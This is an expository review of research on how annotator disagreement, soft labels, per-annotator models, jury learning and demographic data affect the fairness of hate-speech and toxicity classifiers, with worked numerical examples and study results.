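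In the second example, 40% of annotators are prejudiced and flag every harmless post about a certain group, while the other 60% flag none of them. Nobody flags similar posts about other groups, so the gap in the votes is 0.40. Majority voting reduces the gap to 0 because the prejudiced annotators lose every vote. A soft-label model learns a score of 0.40 for the posts about this group, so it flags none of them with a cut-off of 0.5. But a platform that wants to avoid missing harmful posts might choose a cut-off of 0.3. The model would then flag every harmless post about the group, and the gap would rise from 0.40 to 1.

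Both examples assume that many people vote on each post. With few votes, the majority depends partly on which annotators happened to see the post. The next table gives the chance that a majority flags a post when each annotator is drawn at random from the pool.

| Votes per post | 55% of the pool would flag it | 45% would | Gap | 40% would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 0.15 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 0.19 | 32% |
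| 7 | 61% | 39% | 0.22 | 29% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 0.69 | 2% |

With three votes, majority voting therefore widens the first gap only from 0.10 to 0.15. But the text of a post doesn't show which annotators labelled it, so a model learns the average of the hard labels, about 0.57 for one group and 0.43 for the other. A cut-off of 0.5 then separates the groups completely, as it does with soft labels.

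Majority voting also protects less well against the prejudiced 40% of annotators when each post gets few votes. With three votes per post, they form the majority 35% of the time, so a model trained on the hard labels learns a score of about 0.35 for harmless posts about the group. At a cut-off of 0.3, it flags all of these posts, as the soft-label model does. The hard-label score falls below 0.3 only when each post has seven or more votes.

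Real posts vary more than these. Suppose the share of "toxic" votes is spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.75 for posts by the first group, and between 0.25 and 0.65 for posts by the second. The averages are still 0.55 and 0.45. A soft-label model that predicts each share perfectly would lead to these decisions:

| Cut-off | First group's posts flagged | Second group's posts flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
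| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is largest when the cut-off falls in the middle of both groups' scores. At a cut-off of 0.2, the gap is zero because the system flags everyone, so a zero gap does not prove that the system treats people well.

### Hard, soft and per-annotator models on hate speech

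*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares all three ways of using votes on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Among the contested posts in the test set, 42.6% had only votes for "hate speech" and "offensive", so the annotators disagreed only about how bad the post was.

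The researchers trained three versions of the language model BERT. One learned the majority labels and another the soft labels. The third, a per-annotator version, had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

| Measure | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
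| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about posts split between hate and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy. The per-annotator model did slightly better on posts that annotators agreed on and worse on contested ones, especially those that most annotators had called offensive. All three models predicted the majority label on about 70% of contested posts. A platform that acts on the top-ranked class would therefore make much the same decisions, with much the same bias, whether its model was trained on soft or hard labels.

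The accuracy figures should be read with care because Muhumuza and colleagues scored every model against the majority label. If two annotators chose "offensive" and one chose "hate speech", a model that answered "hate speech" was marked wrong, although one annotator agreed with it. Part of the drop on contested posts is also unavoidable. Suppose 60% of the annotator pool would call a certain kind of post offensive and 40% would call it hate speech. When three random annotators split 2–1 on such posts, the majority is "offensive" 60% of the time. Even a classifier that knew these percentages could therefore score only 60% on the split posts, close to what the hard- and soft-label models achieved across all contested posts.

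The per-annotator model's weak result is little evidence against learning from individuals, because averaging its 106 outputs merged the annotators' views again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can remove minority views that the separate outputs had captured. An alternative called jury learning lets a developer choose how much weight each demographic group gets in the final prediction. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test it because HateXplain contains no information about its annotators' backgrounds.

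The clearest effect was on confidence. On posts that annotators were split between calling hate and offensive, the hard-label model gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the soft-label model and 0.50 for the per-annotator model. Lower confidence in errors is useful if it warns a moderator. But the comparison covers only errors, so a model that was less confident about everything would also do well on it.

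HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. The researchers compared pairs of annotators who had split between hate and offensive on the same post. In 73.1% of the pairs, the words both had marked made up at least 30% of the words either had marked, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. Misreading would not easily explain this, so many of the annotators probably drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. With three votes per post, however, a 2–1 split can still be one person's mistake, and the data can't be used to link the different thresholds to any social group.

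### Sexism in Arabic comments

A model's accuracy against majority labels can hide changes in how well it matches the annotators' votes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) measured both on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist towards women, and they disagreed on 34.1% of them.

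The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on hard labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels. Scores against the majority label hardly differed between the three methods. The researchers also measured each model's distance from the annotators' votes by doubling the difference between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible. Averaged over both models and the three dialects, the distance was 0.508 for hard labels, 0.486 for soft labels and 0.470 for per-annotator models. Most of the individual differences were too small to be certain.

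The averages combine two opposite changes. On contested comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments than hard labels did in seven of eight comparisons. On unanimous comments, they moved predictions further away in six of the eight. Bazaid and Zubiaga say this would happen if soft labels generally pulled predictions towards the middle of the scale.

Suppose a hard-label model predicts 0.95 for two comments and a soft-label model predicts 0.80 for both. If two of three annotators called the first comment sexist, the soft-label prediction is closer to their votes, with a distance of 0.27 instead of 0.57 (summed over both classes). If all three called the second comment sexist, it is further away, at 0.40 instead of 0.10. The same shift toward the middle would raise the scores of comments that nobody found sexist, bringing them closer to a cautious cut-off such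 as 0.3 and putting their authors at a disadvantage.

Soft labels would do less damage if the models could distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that a model's score is closer to 0.5 for a randomly chosen contested comment than for a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The best result was 0.672, from a per-annotator AraBERT model on Saudi comments. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached between 0.586 and 0.600. Soft labels usually gave a higher AUROC than hard labels, but by no more than 0.039.

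Some soft-label models found more of the contested comments, but only by marking too many comments as contested. AraBERT marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, when the real share was 25%. A prediction near the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence that people would disagree about the comment.

### A language model's errors on religious advice

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it on their data. On the combined test set, its F1 score against the majority label was slightly higher than the hard-label AraBERT model's (0.799 against 0.771), but it made different kinds of mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of its errors, depending on the test set, were on comments that it labelled sexist when the majority had not.

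A member of the research team manually sorted 89 of these comments by topic. GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged all 89 under two different prompts, while both Arabic models had correctly flagged none of them. The largest category, with 35 comments, was religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had judged 23 of these 35 not sexist. Another 22 comments were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law.

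The prompts contained the annotators' definition of sexism, so a mismatch in definitions can't fully explain the errors. The researchers could not determine whether the model was biased against religious content or interpreted gender norms differently from the annotators. They categorized only the errors, so it is unknown what share of all religious comments the model flagged.

The two Arabic models made the opposite mistake, missing sexist comments. Of the 73 comments that both missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught, 21 had a sexist generalisation within a longer text, and 20 prescribed roles for women or praised them in a patronising way. All three annotators had labelled 35 of the 73 sexist. A platform that used GPT-5.6 Terra would mostly be unfair to authors, particularly those who write about religion, while one that used the Arabic models would more often fail the women written about. The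 F1 scores do not reflect this difference.

The annotators' votes are not a neutral standard either. Each dialect had only three annotators, two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, and other people in the same countries might object to comments that all three accepted. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two of the annotators 83–85% of the time but with the third, who called far fewer comments sexist, only 73% of the time. A model can therefore match the majority well and still agree with one annotator much less than with the others. The Arabic models' agreement with the three annotators varied by at most three percentage points.

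### People who disagree with others are harder to predict

Per-annotator models should be the fairest to annotators with unusual opinions, since they keep each person's labels separate. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) examined whether such methods work equally well for everyone. They hid some of each annotator's answers in 46 English datasets of ratings and yes-or-no labels, then measured how well 15 algorithms predicted the hidden answers.

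An annotator's disagreement rate is how often other people gave a different answer to the same text. Prediction error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the rating range so that scales of different lengths are comparable. An annotator whose disagreement rate was one standard deviation above average had a prediction error 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033).

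On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds 250 to the average squared error. If the typical error were 32 points for an average annotator, it would be about 36 for this one. The effect is modest, but it remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out one family of algorithms each time.

They had also expected worse predictions for people who had labelled few texts, but found no significant effect (0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). If that holds elsewhere, collecting more labels from the same dissenters may not close the gap. However, the study compared existing annotators and did not add or remove labels, so it can't show what more data would do.

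Some of the effect may come from careless annotators rather than unfairness. Careless annotators disagree with others and are also hard to predict, because they have no consistent opinion to learn. The study relied on the original datasets to have excluded them. It also classified annotators by their answers, not by demographic group. It is good evidence that current methods favour people with common opinions, but it does not establish that they favour any particular race, gender or age group.

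### Tests of soft labels and fairness

Researchers have seldom tested directly whether soft labels make a model fairer. An early test, van Raalte's (2024) University of Twente master's thesis, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, found less bias across annotator groups with soft labels. Van Raalte trained small neural networks on hard or soft labels from a hate-speech dataset with 39,565 posts and 7,912 annotators. For each group of annotators, van Raalte divided the share of posts that the model labeled as hate speech by the share that the group had labeled as hate speech. A ratio of 1 means that the model flags posts as often as the group does.

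| Annotator group | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Asian and Latin (range of three ratios) | 0.70–0.75 | 0.91–0.94 |
| White | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Women over 40 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Men over 40 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Women under 40 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Men under 40 | 0.99 | 1.25 |

With soft labels, the ratios for the underrepresented groups came much closer to 1, and accuracy fell only slightly. The thesis presents this as a reduction in bias. But every ratio in the table rose by roughly a quarter, which suggests that the soft-label model simply called more posts hate speech. The gap between White annotators and the other three racial groups barely changed (0.13–0.18 with hard labels, 0.13–0.16 with soft labels), and the gap between younger men and older women grew from 0.22 to 0.30. Lowering the hard-label model's cut-off might have produced similar results.

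Another reason to treat the thesis as weak evidence about vote shares is that van Raalte turned the soft predictions back into single labels before scoring them. Van Raalte did this to compare the two models on the same terms, and acknowledges that it lost some of the detail that soft labels add.

*On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods more thoroughly. It tested soft labels and three other ways of training on all the votes against training on the majority vote, and got different results for different people. Kurniawan and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed study at a computational linguistics conference in 2026.

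They used two datasets. The first contains social media posts, each labelled for offensiveness by three crowd workers, and tests fairness to the groups the posts target. The second contains about 11,000 requests for legal help. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers marked which of 33 areas of law each request involved. This dataset tests fairness to the groups who wrote the requests, such as older people, people on low incomes and Indigenous people.

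The researchers measured performance by how much the model's predictions overlapped with the annotators' vote shares. For each group, they compared performance on texts that involve the group with performance on the rest, and divided the worse result by the better. They then averaged these ratios over groups and classes, so a score of 100 would mean equal performance on both sets of texts for every group and class.

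| Dataset and model | Fairness, majority vote | Fairness, soft labels | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts, OLMo | 45.7 | 46.3 | No |
| Offensive posts, RoBERTa | 42.9 | 48.5 | No |
| Legal requests, OLMo | 62.3 | 72.2 | Yes |
| Legal requests, RoBERTa | 67.3 | 72.3 | Yes |

Across the four methods and two models tested, fairness to the people who wrote legal requests improved significantly in six of eight comparisons. Fairness to the people targeted by posts changed significantly in only one of eight, where it got worse.

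In these results, all groups have about the same weight or, for the legal data, the weight that the legal charity involved had chosen. Kurniawan and colleagues then recalculated the scores with thousands of random weightings. For most combinations of model and method, there were more than 70% of weightings in which majority-vote training was not significantly fairer. But when they gave priority to the groups with the lowest scores, majority-vote training was significantly fairer in around half of the weightings. This is a serious qualification for anyone mainly concerned with those groups.

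The researchers varied the weight of minority votes to find out where the gains on the legal data came from. They raised each vote share to the power 1/τ and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For the soft label (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), setting τ to 0.5 gives about (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), which is closer to a hard label. Setting it to 2 gives about (0.46, 0.27, 0.27), which strengthens the minority. Fairness was low when τ was small, rose as minority votes gained weight, and peaked at τ = 1, which leaves the soft label unchanged. So the minority votes contained useful information, but exaggerating them did not improve fairness further.

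Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that lawyers in rare specialities recognise legal problems that their colleagues miss, and that these problems are more common among certain groups of clients. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, majority voting discarded expert knowledge, which is the opposite of the example with the prejudiced 40%.

The test groups were small. Only 29 people in the legal test set said they were LGBTQ+, and 19 said they lived in public housing. Each result also comes from only three training runs. Because both datasets use the annotators' votes as the correct answer, a prejudice shared by most annotators would not lower the fairness score.

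### Training on one group's labels

A developer who wants a model to serve a particular group might train it only on that group's labels. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with pairs of similar comments that mention different groups, such as two religions. The researchers asked 1,000 people whether a moderator should treat the two comments alike, and what they thought the average American would say. Each person judged 20 pairs, and the researchers added answers from an earlier dataset.

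Each classifier was trained on the answers of one demographic group and tested on every group. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two possible answers. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training labels from | Tested on non-White annotators | Tested on White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |

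The classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted both White and non-White annotators' labels better than the one trained on non-White annotators' labels. Classifiers trained on men's labels predicted women's labels at least as well as those trained on women's own labels (62.7% against 62.0%, a difference within the margin of error). Some groups' labels were easier to predict regardless of the training data. Lerner and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the groups differ in the amount of data and in how much their members disagree with each other.

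Combining the groups' classifiers worked better. Each classifier had one vote, so groups with more annotators did not automatically dominate. The researchers compared the combined classifiers with a single classifier trained on all the labels, for 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The combined classifiers did significantly better for nine of these, and the single classifier did better for none. The groups that gained most included small ones, but also one of the larger groups, White women over 38 who were independent voters.

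That pattern leaves some doubt about the cause, because several classifiers voting together often do better than one, even without any change in whose opinions count. A comparison with several classifiers trained on random samples would have separated the two effects. The classifiers also learned to predict what annotators expected the average American to say, because too few people had given their own opinion in the earlier dataset. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a group's own labels will produce the best model for that group.

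### What decides the direction

As in the earlier examples, suppose some share of the annotator pool wrongly flags harmless posts about a group, and each post has many votes. A hard-label model flags these posts if that share is above 50%, and a soft-label model flags them if it is above the cut-off. The two models therefore make different decisions only if the share lies between the cut-off and 50%.

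| Share of the pool that wrongly flags | Hard labels | Soft labels, cut-off 0.3 | Soft labels, cut-off 0.5 | Soft labels, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| 40% | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| 60% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 80% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Soft labels increase bias when a minority of annotators is prejudiced and the cut-off is low. They reduce it when a modest majority is prejudiced and the cut-off is high, because the other annotators' votes keep the score below the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5 they change nothing, which fits the nearly identical accuracy of hard and soft labels in the HateXplain study. These boundaries are less clear when each post has fewer votes, as the three-vote example showed.

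Keeping the votes reduces bias when the minority is right. Suppose 40% of annotators recognise a coded insult that the others miss. The same cut-off of 0.3 that spread the prejudice now removes the insult and protects the people written about, while hard labels leave it in place. The legal requests may be a real example. A vote share of 0.40 doesn't show whether the minority is informed or prejudiced, so the effect of keeping the votes depends on what the dissenters know about the task.

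The effect on bias also depends on how people use the output. Ranking posts for a human reader can keep a gap of 0.10 at its original size, while removing posts automatically may turn it into a gap of 1. Kurniawan and colleagues advise developers to decide what fairness means in their application before choosing a training method, and then to measure it. For a system that makes decisions, that means comparing the groups' vote shares, scores and final outcomes at the cut-off the system will use.

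## Which disagreements should be kept

A developer who keeps minority votes has to decide which of them should influence the model. Some researchers would keep them all. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) proposed "data perspectivism", which builds annotators' differing opinions into a system instead of reducing them to one "gold" answer. In a conference talk, Basile presented the strongest version of this idea, "never aggregate human annotations".

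### The argument for keeping every vote

The argument has three premises:

1. The question has no single right answer.
2. Each annotator's answer is a legitimate reading.
3. Dropping any answer silences someone.

Researchers usually state these premises cautiously. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) says that several valid perspectives "may" exist on subjective tasks, and *Perspectives in Play* warns that ignoring individual opinions "can" under-represent minorities. This caution is justified because the premises hold for some dissenting votes but not others.

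Suppose five annotators judge whether each of three posts is hateful. Each time, four agree and one dissents.

- A post opposes banning a religious group from a school. One annotator misses the word "don't" and labels it hateful.
- A post contains a dialect phrase that sounds like a threat to outsiders. Four annotators label it hateful, but the fifth speaks the dialect and recognises a friendly joke.
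- A post insults a stranger with a slur. Four annotators label it hateful. The fifth understands the post and thinks the slur is harmless.

The first premise fails for the misread sentence because people may reasonably disagree about what counts as hateful, but not about whether the post contains "don't". There is also a correct answer about what the dialect phrase means to its speakers, and the dissenter has it. Keeping every vote gives that annotator, the only informed one, 20% of the label. The slur is the only example where annotators agree on the facts but disagree about the label.

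Some answers can be wrong even when a question has no single right answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The second premise therefore needs its own defence, and the vote on the slur is the hardest to defend.

The annotator who missed "don't" would probably change the label after a second look, so correcting it silences nobody. Dropping the dialect speaker's vote silences someone who knows more than the other annotators. Dropping the dissenting vote on the slur also silences someone, but keeping it can harm the people the slur targets. It lowers the post's score from 1 to 0.8, so a platform that removes only posts scoring above 0.9 would leave the insult online.

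The argument is therefore a better reason to store every vote than to train on all of them equally. A team that deletes a vote can't later correct, study or reweight it.

### Error, prejudice and legitimate difference

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, objects to both majority voting and including every vote. Majority voting tends to capture the majority group's attitudes. Including every vote leaves open what to do with racist and sexist opinions, and how to tell a rare, valid opinion from a mistake or a malicious label. Mohammad suggests statistical methods that find several appropriate labels while discarding noise, plus separate manual checks for prejudice. Prejudiced labels may still be useful to a project that studies prejudice.

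Plank favours keeping human label variation but warns that amplifying some people's voices might harm others. Plank also points out that the same methods can include groups that a majority vote would leave behind.

Removing prejudiced votes means taking a side, but perspectivists reply that majority voting also does so implicitly. It gives every annotator equal weight, however much they know about the subject and however much the model's decisions will affect them. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues add that when a team lets votes define hate speech, the boundary is hard to locate and therefore hard to contest. This is a good objection to treating the majority as neutral, but it applies equally to keeping every vote, which gives prejudiced annotators influence in proportion to their numbers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues similarly criticise perspectivist research for often not stating whose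 views should have priority and which disagreements are acceptable.

"Bias" can mean statistical deviation or prejudice, and an annotator's distance from the other annotators doesn't measure prejudice. Suppose four annotators rate a dialect phrase 3 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, and a speaker of the dialect rates it 0. The average is 2.4. If a team treats that average as the truth, the dialect speaker has the largest statistical bias, at −2.4, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. But any prejudice here would be in the average, which the other four ratings raised.

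A team can't decide which disagreements to keep just by calling the task subjective. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular argument in which people treat disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as genuine.

A team can avoid this circularity by collecting evidence other than votes. Asking annotators to label the same post again would probably expose the missed "don't", but a prejudiced annotator may give the same answer every time. Asking them to explain their labels reveals more. Gruber and colleagues describe a method in which annotators do this and a second round of judgements checks whether the explanations are valid. The dialect speaker could then tell the others what the phrase means. But the annotator who accepts the slur might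 also explain their label clearly, and someone would still have to decide whether a moderation system should act on that view.

### Recording beliefs or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a team should decide before labelling begins which disagreements to keep. It can build a "descriptive" dataset, which records what annotators believe, as a survey does, or a "prescriptive" one, in which annotators set aside their own views and apply a written rule. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs a descriptive dataset, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs a prescriptive one.

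To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

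Fleiss' kappa measures how much several annotators agree beyond chance. One label was much more common than the other, so annotators giving personal views would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 73.9% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.20.

Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for their personal views, with no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the definition probably fell back on their own beliefs. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets have the same weakness, because their creators neither encouraged annotators to use their personal views nor gave them enough guidance to do otherwise.

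The type of dataset determines which of the three dissenters made an error.

| Dissenting vote | Dataset that records beliefs | Dataset that applies a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misread sentence | Error | Error |
| Dialect speaker's reading | Valid | Correct if the rule is to judge what speakers mean; unresolved if the rule doesn't cover dialect |
| Slur considered harmless | Valid as a record of that belief | Error if the rule classes the slur as hateful |

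When annotators label a slur acceptable, researchers surveying attitudes should keep those labels, but developers building a moderation dataset should correct them. Problems arise when a developer trains a moderation system on the survey, because an accurate record of how many people tolerate a slur then influences whether the slur stays online.

A written rule moves the moral choice from the annotators to the people who write the rule. The kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines could still be unfair. Röttger and colleagues warn that a rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it. The advantage of a written rule is that anyone can read it and object to it.

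Rules also leave gaps, even when they run to 300 pages, like the guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they used for each item, because most projects lose that information. A reviewer could then see whether two annotators applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

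Even when a rule is clear, labels may depend on how the team asks the question. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that prohibited those features. Annotators were less likely to report a violation than to report the prohibited features. A school that trained a model on the feature labels could therefore punish more pupils than people applying the dress code would.

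### Predicting how the targeted group would vote

Guidelines can tell annotators to consider what a post means to the people it concerns, but many annotators won't know. A developer could instead give more weight to the votes of people who do. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a system that predicts how members of the group a text may harm would rate it. They argue that members are usually well placed to judge because they have relevant experience and suffer the consequences.

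The data came from a large set of social media comments. Five people had rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4, then answered questions about their backgrounds and online experiences. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-2, reads the comment and lists the groups it may harm.
2. The program converts different names for a group into a standard one and looks for annotators who belong to it.
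3. A second language model, RoBERTa, receives the comment and a written description of each annotator, and predicts that person's rating.
4. The program collects the predicted ratings of the group's members, so that a moderator can review comments on which they differ from the majority.

The typical error in predicting the group's average rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. But the method fails if it picks the wrong group. In 100 comments checked by hand, GPT-2 listed exactly the right groups for 58 and at least one right group for 81. For the other 19, the system would have consulted the wrong people or nobody.

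This method suits the slur better than the dialect phrase. It would give priority to the people the slur insults, including any who found it harmless. But a friendly joke in a dialect has no target group for the system to consult. The relevant experts are people who speak that dialect, and GPT-2 was not trained to identify them.

The results also cast doubt on whether demographics are the best guide to people's views. Given only the comment, the model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.88. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.79, as did adding answers about online experiences and opinions instead. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. Adding only race, social media use and whether the person considered toxic posts a problem also gave an error of 0.79. On its own, a person's opinion about toxic posts was slightly more useful than race and much more useful than gender,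 which fits the earlier finding that attitudes can predict labels when race does not.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets the user decide whose votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues designed it because a predicted vote share doesn't show who disagrees or why (*Jury Learning*, 2022).

The user chooses characteristics such as gender, race or politics for each seat on a jury, which usually has twelve seats. A model trained on the same toxicity data predicts how each annotator would rate the new comment, using the annotator's past labels and group memberships. The program then randomly selects annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages, so that a few unusual juries don't decide the result. In the toxicity test, a comment counted as toxic if its result was 1 or more.

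Suppose members of group A would rate a comment 0.4 on average and members of group B would rate it 1.8. A jury with six seats for each group gives an average of (6 × 0.4 + 6 × 1.8) / 12 = 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic. If the user moves one seat from B to A, the average falls to 0.98 and the comment no longer counts as toxic. The system can search for such changes automatically and show the user the smallest one that would reverse a decision.

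Jury learning's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. Its error also varied less between groups of annotators. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning. However, the jurors' ratings are only predictions, and Gordon and colleagues warn that misrepresenting minority views can do substantial harm.

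Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analysed the 16 usable designs. On average, the share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and the juries changed 13.6% of the decisions. For the comments whose labels changed, 46.4% of annotator pairs had disagreed, compared with 37.2% for the others.

These changes are not necessarily improvements, since the study had no independent standard for a good decision. Some may come from the difference between models rather than the choice of jurors. The study compared the moderators' juries with the standard classifier, which was less accurate than the jury model even when the jury consisted of the people who had labelled the comment. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original pool, using the same model, would have isolated the effect of choosing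 different jurors.

Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible, but that choice can still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. A platform could also blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of each jury and letting the people affected challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when jurors are removed on improper grounds.

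### What group membership says about a person

A difference between group averages may be a poor guide to any one member's view. Suppose 60% of group A would call a comment toxic and 40% of group B would. Someone who guesses "toxic" for everyone in A and "not toxic" for everyone in B would be wrong for 40% of people. Treating a group's average as the view of each member is an example of the ecological fallacy.

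Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individual votes. They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 annotators from the same data as the two previous studies. They started with an ordinary per-annotator model. In a second version, they added a layer for each demographic group, so that its members shared part of the model. In a third, they kept these layers but shuffled people among the groups. If demographics contain useful information, the real groups should produce better predictions than the shuffled ones.

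They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately. The F1 scores for gender show the pattern:

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

No difference was statistically significant for any of the four traits, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average score. The result for non-binary people is especially uncertain because there were only 23 of them.

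The study found that demographics added nothing measurable to a model that had already learned from at least 15 or so labels by each person. This does not show that groups label alike. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test race, politics, or combinations of traits such as gender and education. They also used a general measure of toxicity, and groups may differ more on posts about themselves.

A jury learning model given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, better than the standard classifier's 0.90 but much worse than the 0.61 of the full model, which also had information about each individual. Group membership is therefore a weak substitute for a person's own record. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites later work by Orlikowski and others, which found that apparent gains from demographic data often came from learning individual annotators' habits.

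Demographics might be more useful for people whose votes the model has never seen. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate-speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, always testing on new comments and new annotators. For each split, they compared a model that used only the text with one that also used demographics.

Demographics helped most when annotators largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. They also helped more with larger training sets, and when the test annotators' combinations of traits had appeared in training. These are correlations, and disagreement about the test comments no longer predicted the benefit when Cai and Zafarani removed the middle label, "unclear".

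The gains were small. In a favourable example, real demographics raised the AUC (also called AUROC, with guessing scoring 50 here) from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled demographics lowered it to 64.5. In another example, where the data was split differently, real demographics made no difference.

Cai and Zafarani built a model that predicts from the text first, then adds a demographic correction. The correction is larger when the text-only prediction is less certain. The model's gains came mainly from contested comments, and it could do worse than the text-only model when all the annotators agreed. The largest gain, 4.2 points of AUC, was on a dataset with 262 annotators, many of whom appeared in both training and testing. An unusual combination of traits could have identified a particular annotator, so some of the gain may have come from learning individual annotators' habits. On the larger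 dataset, where the model was tested on annotators it had not seen in training, the gain was at most 0.3 points.

### Stereotypes, privacy and the burden on targeted groups

A system that predicts votes from group membership risks inventing opinions for people nobody asked. Earlier studies found stereotypes in the labels, and these invented opinions would add stereotypes about the annotators. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against assuming that all members of a group agree, and against using predictions as a token substitute for including those members. Jury learning reduces the first risk by modelling individuals and showing how much a group's members differ. But its final decision is a single number, which hides those differences from anyone who sees only the result.

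Better predictions also require more personal information. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers in their data belonged to only one annotator. Even with names removed, someone who knows a few facts about an annotator may be able to find that person's votes. The danger is greatest for people whose sexuality, religion or ethnicity exposes them to persecution, who may not be able to identify themselves safely at all. Asking about social media use and opinions instead of sexuality or gender identity would reduce the risk, with little loss of accuracy in that study.

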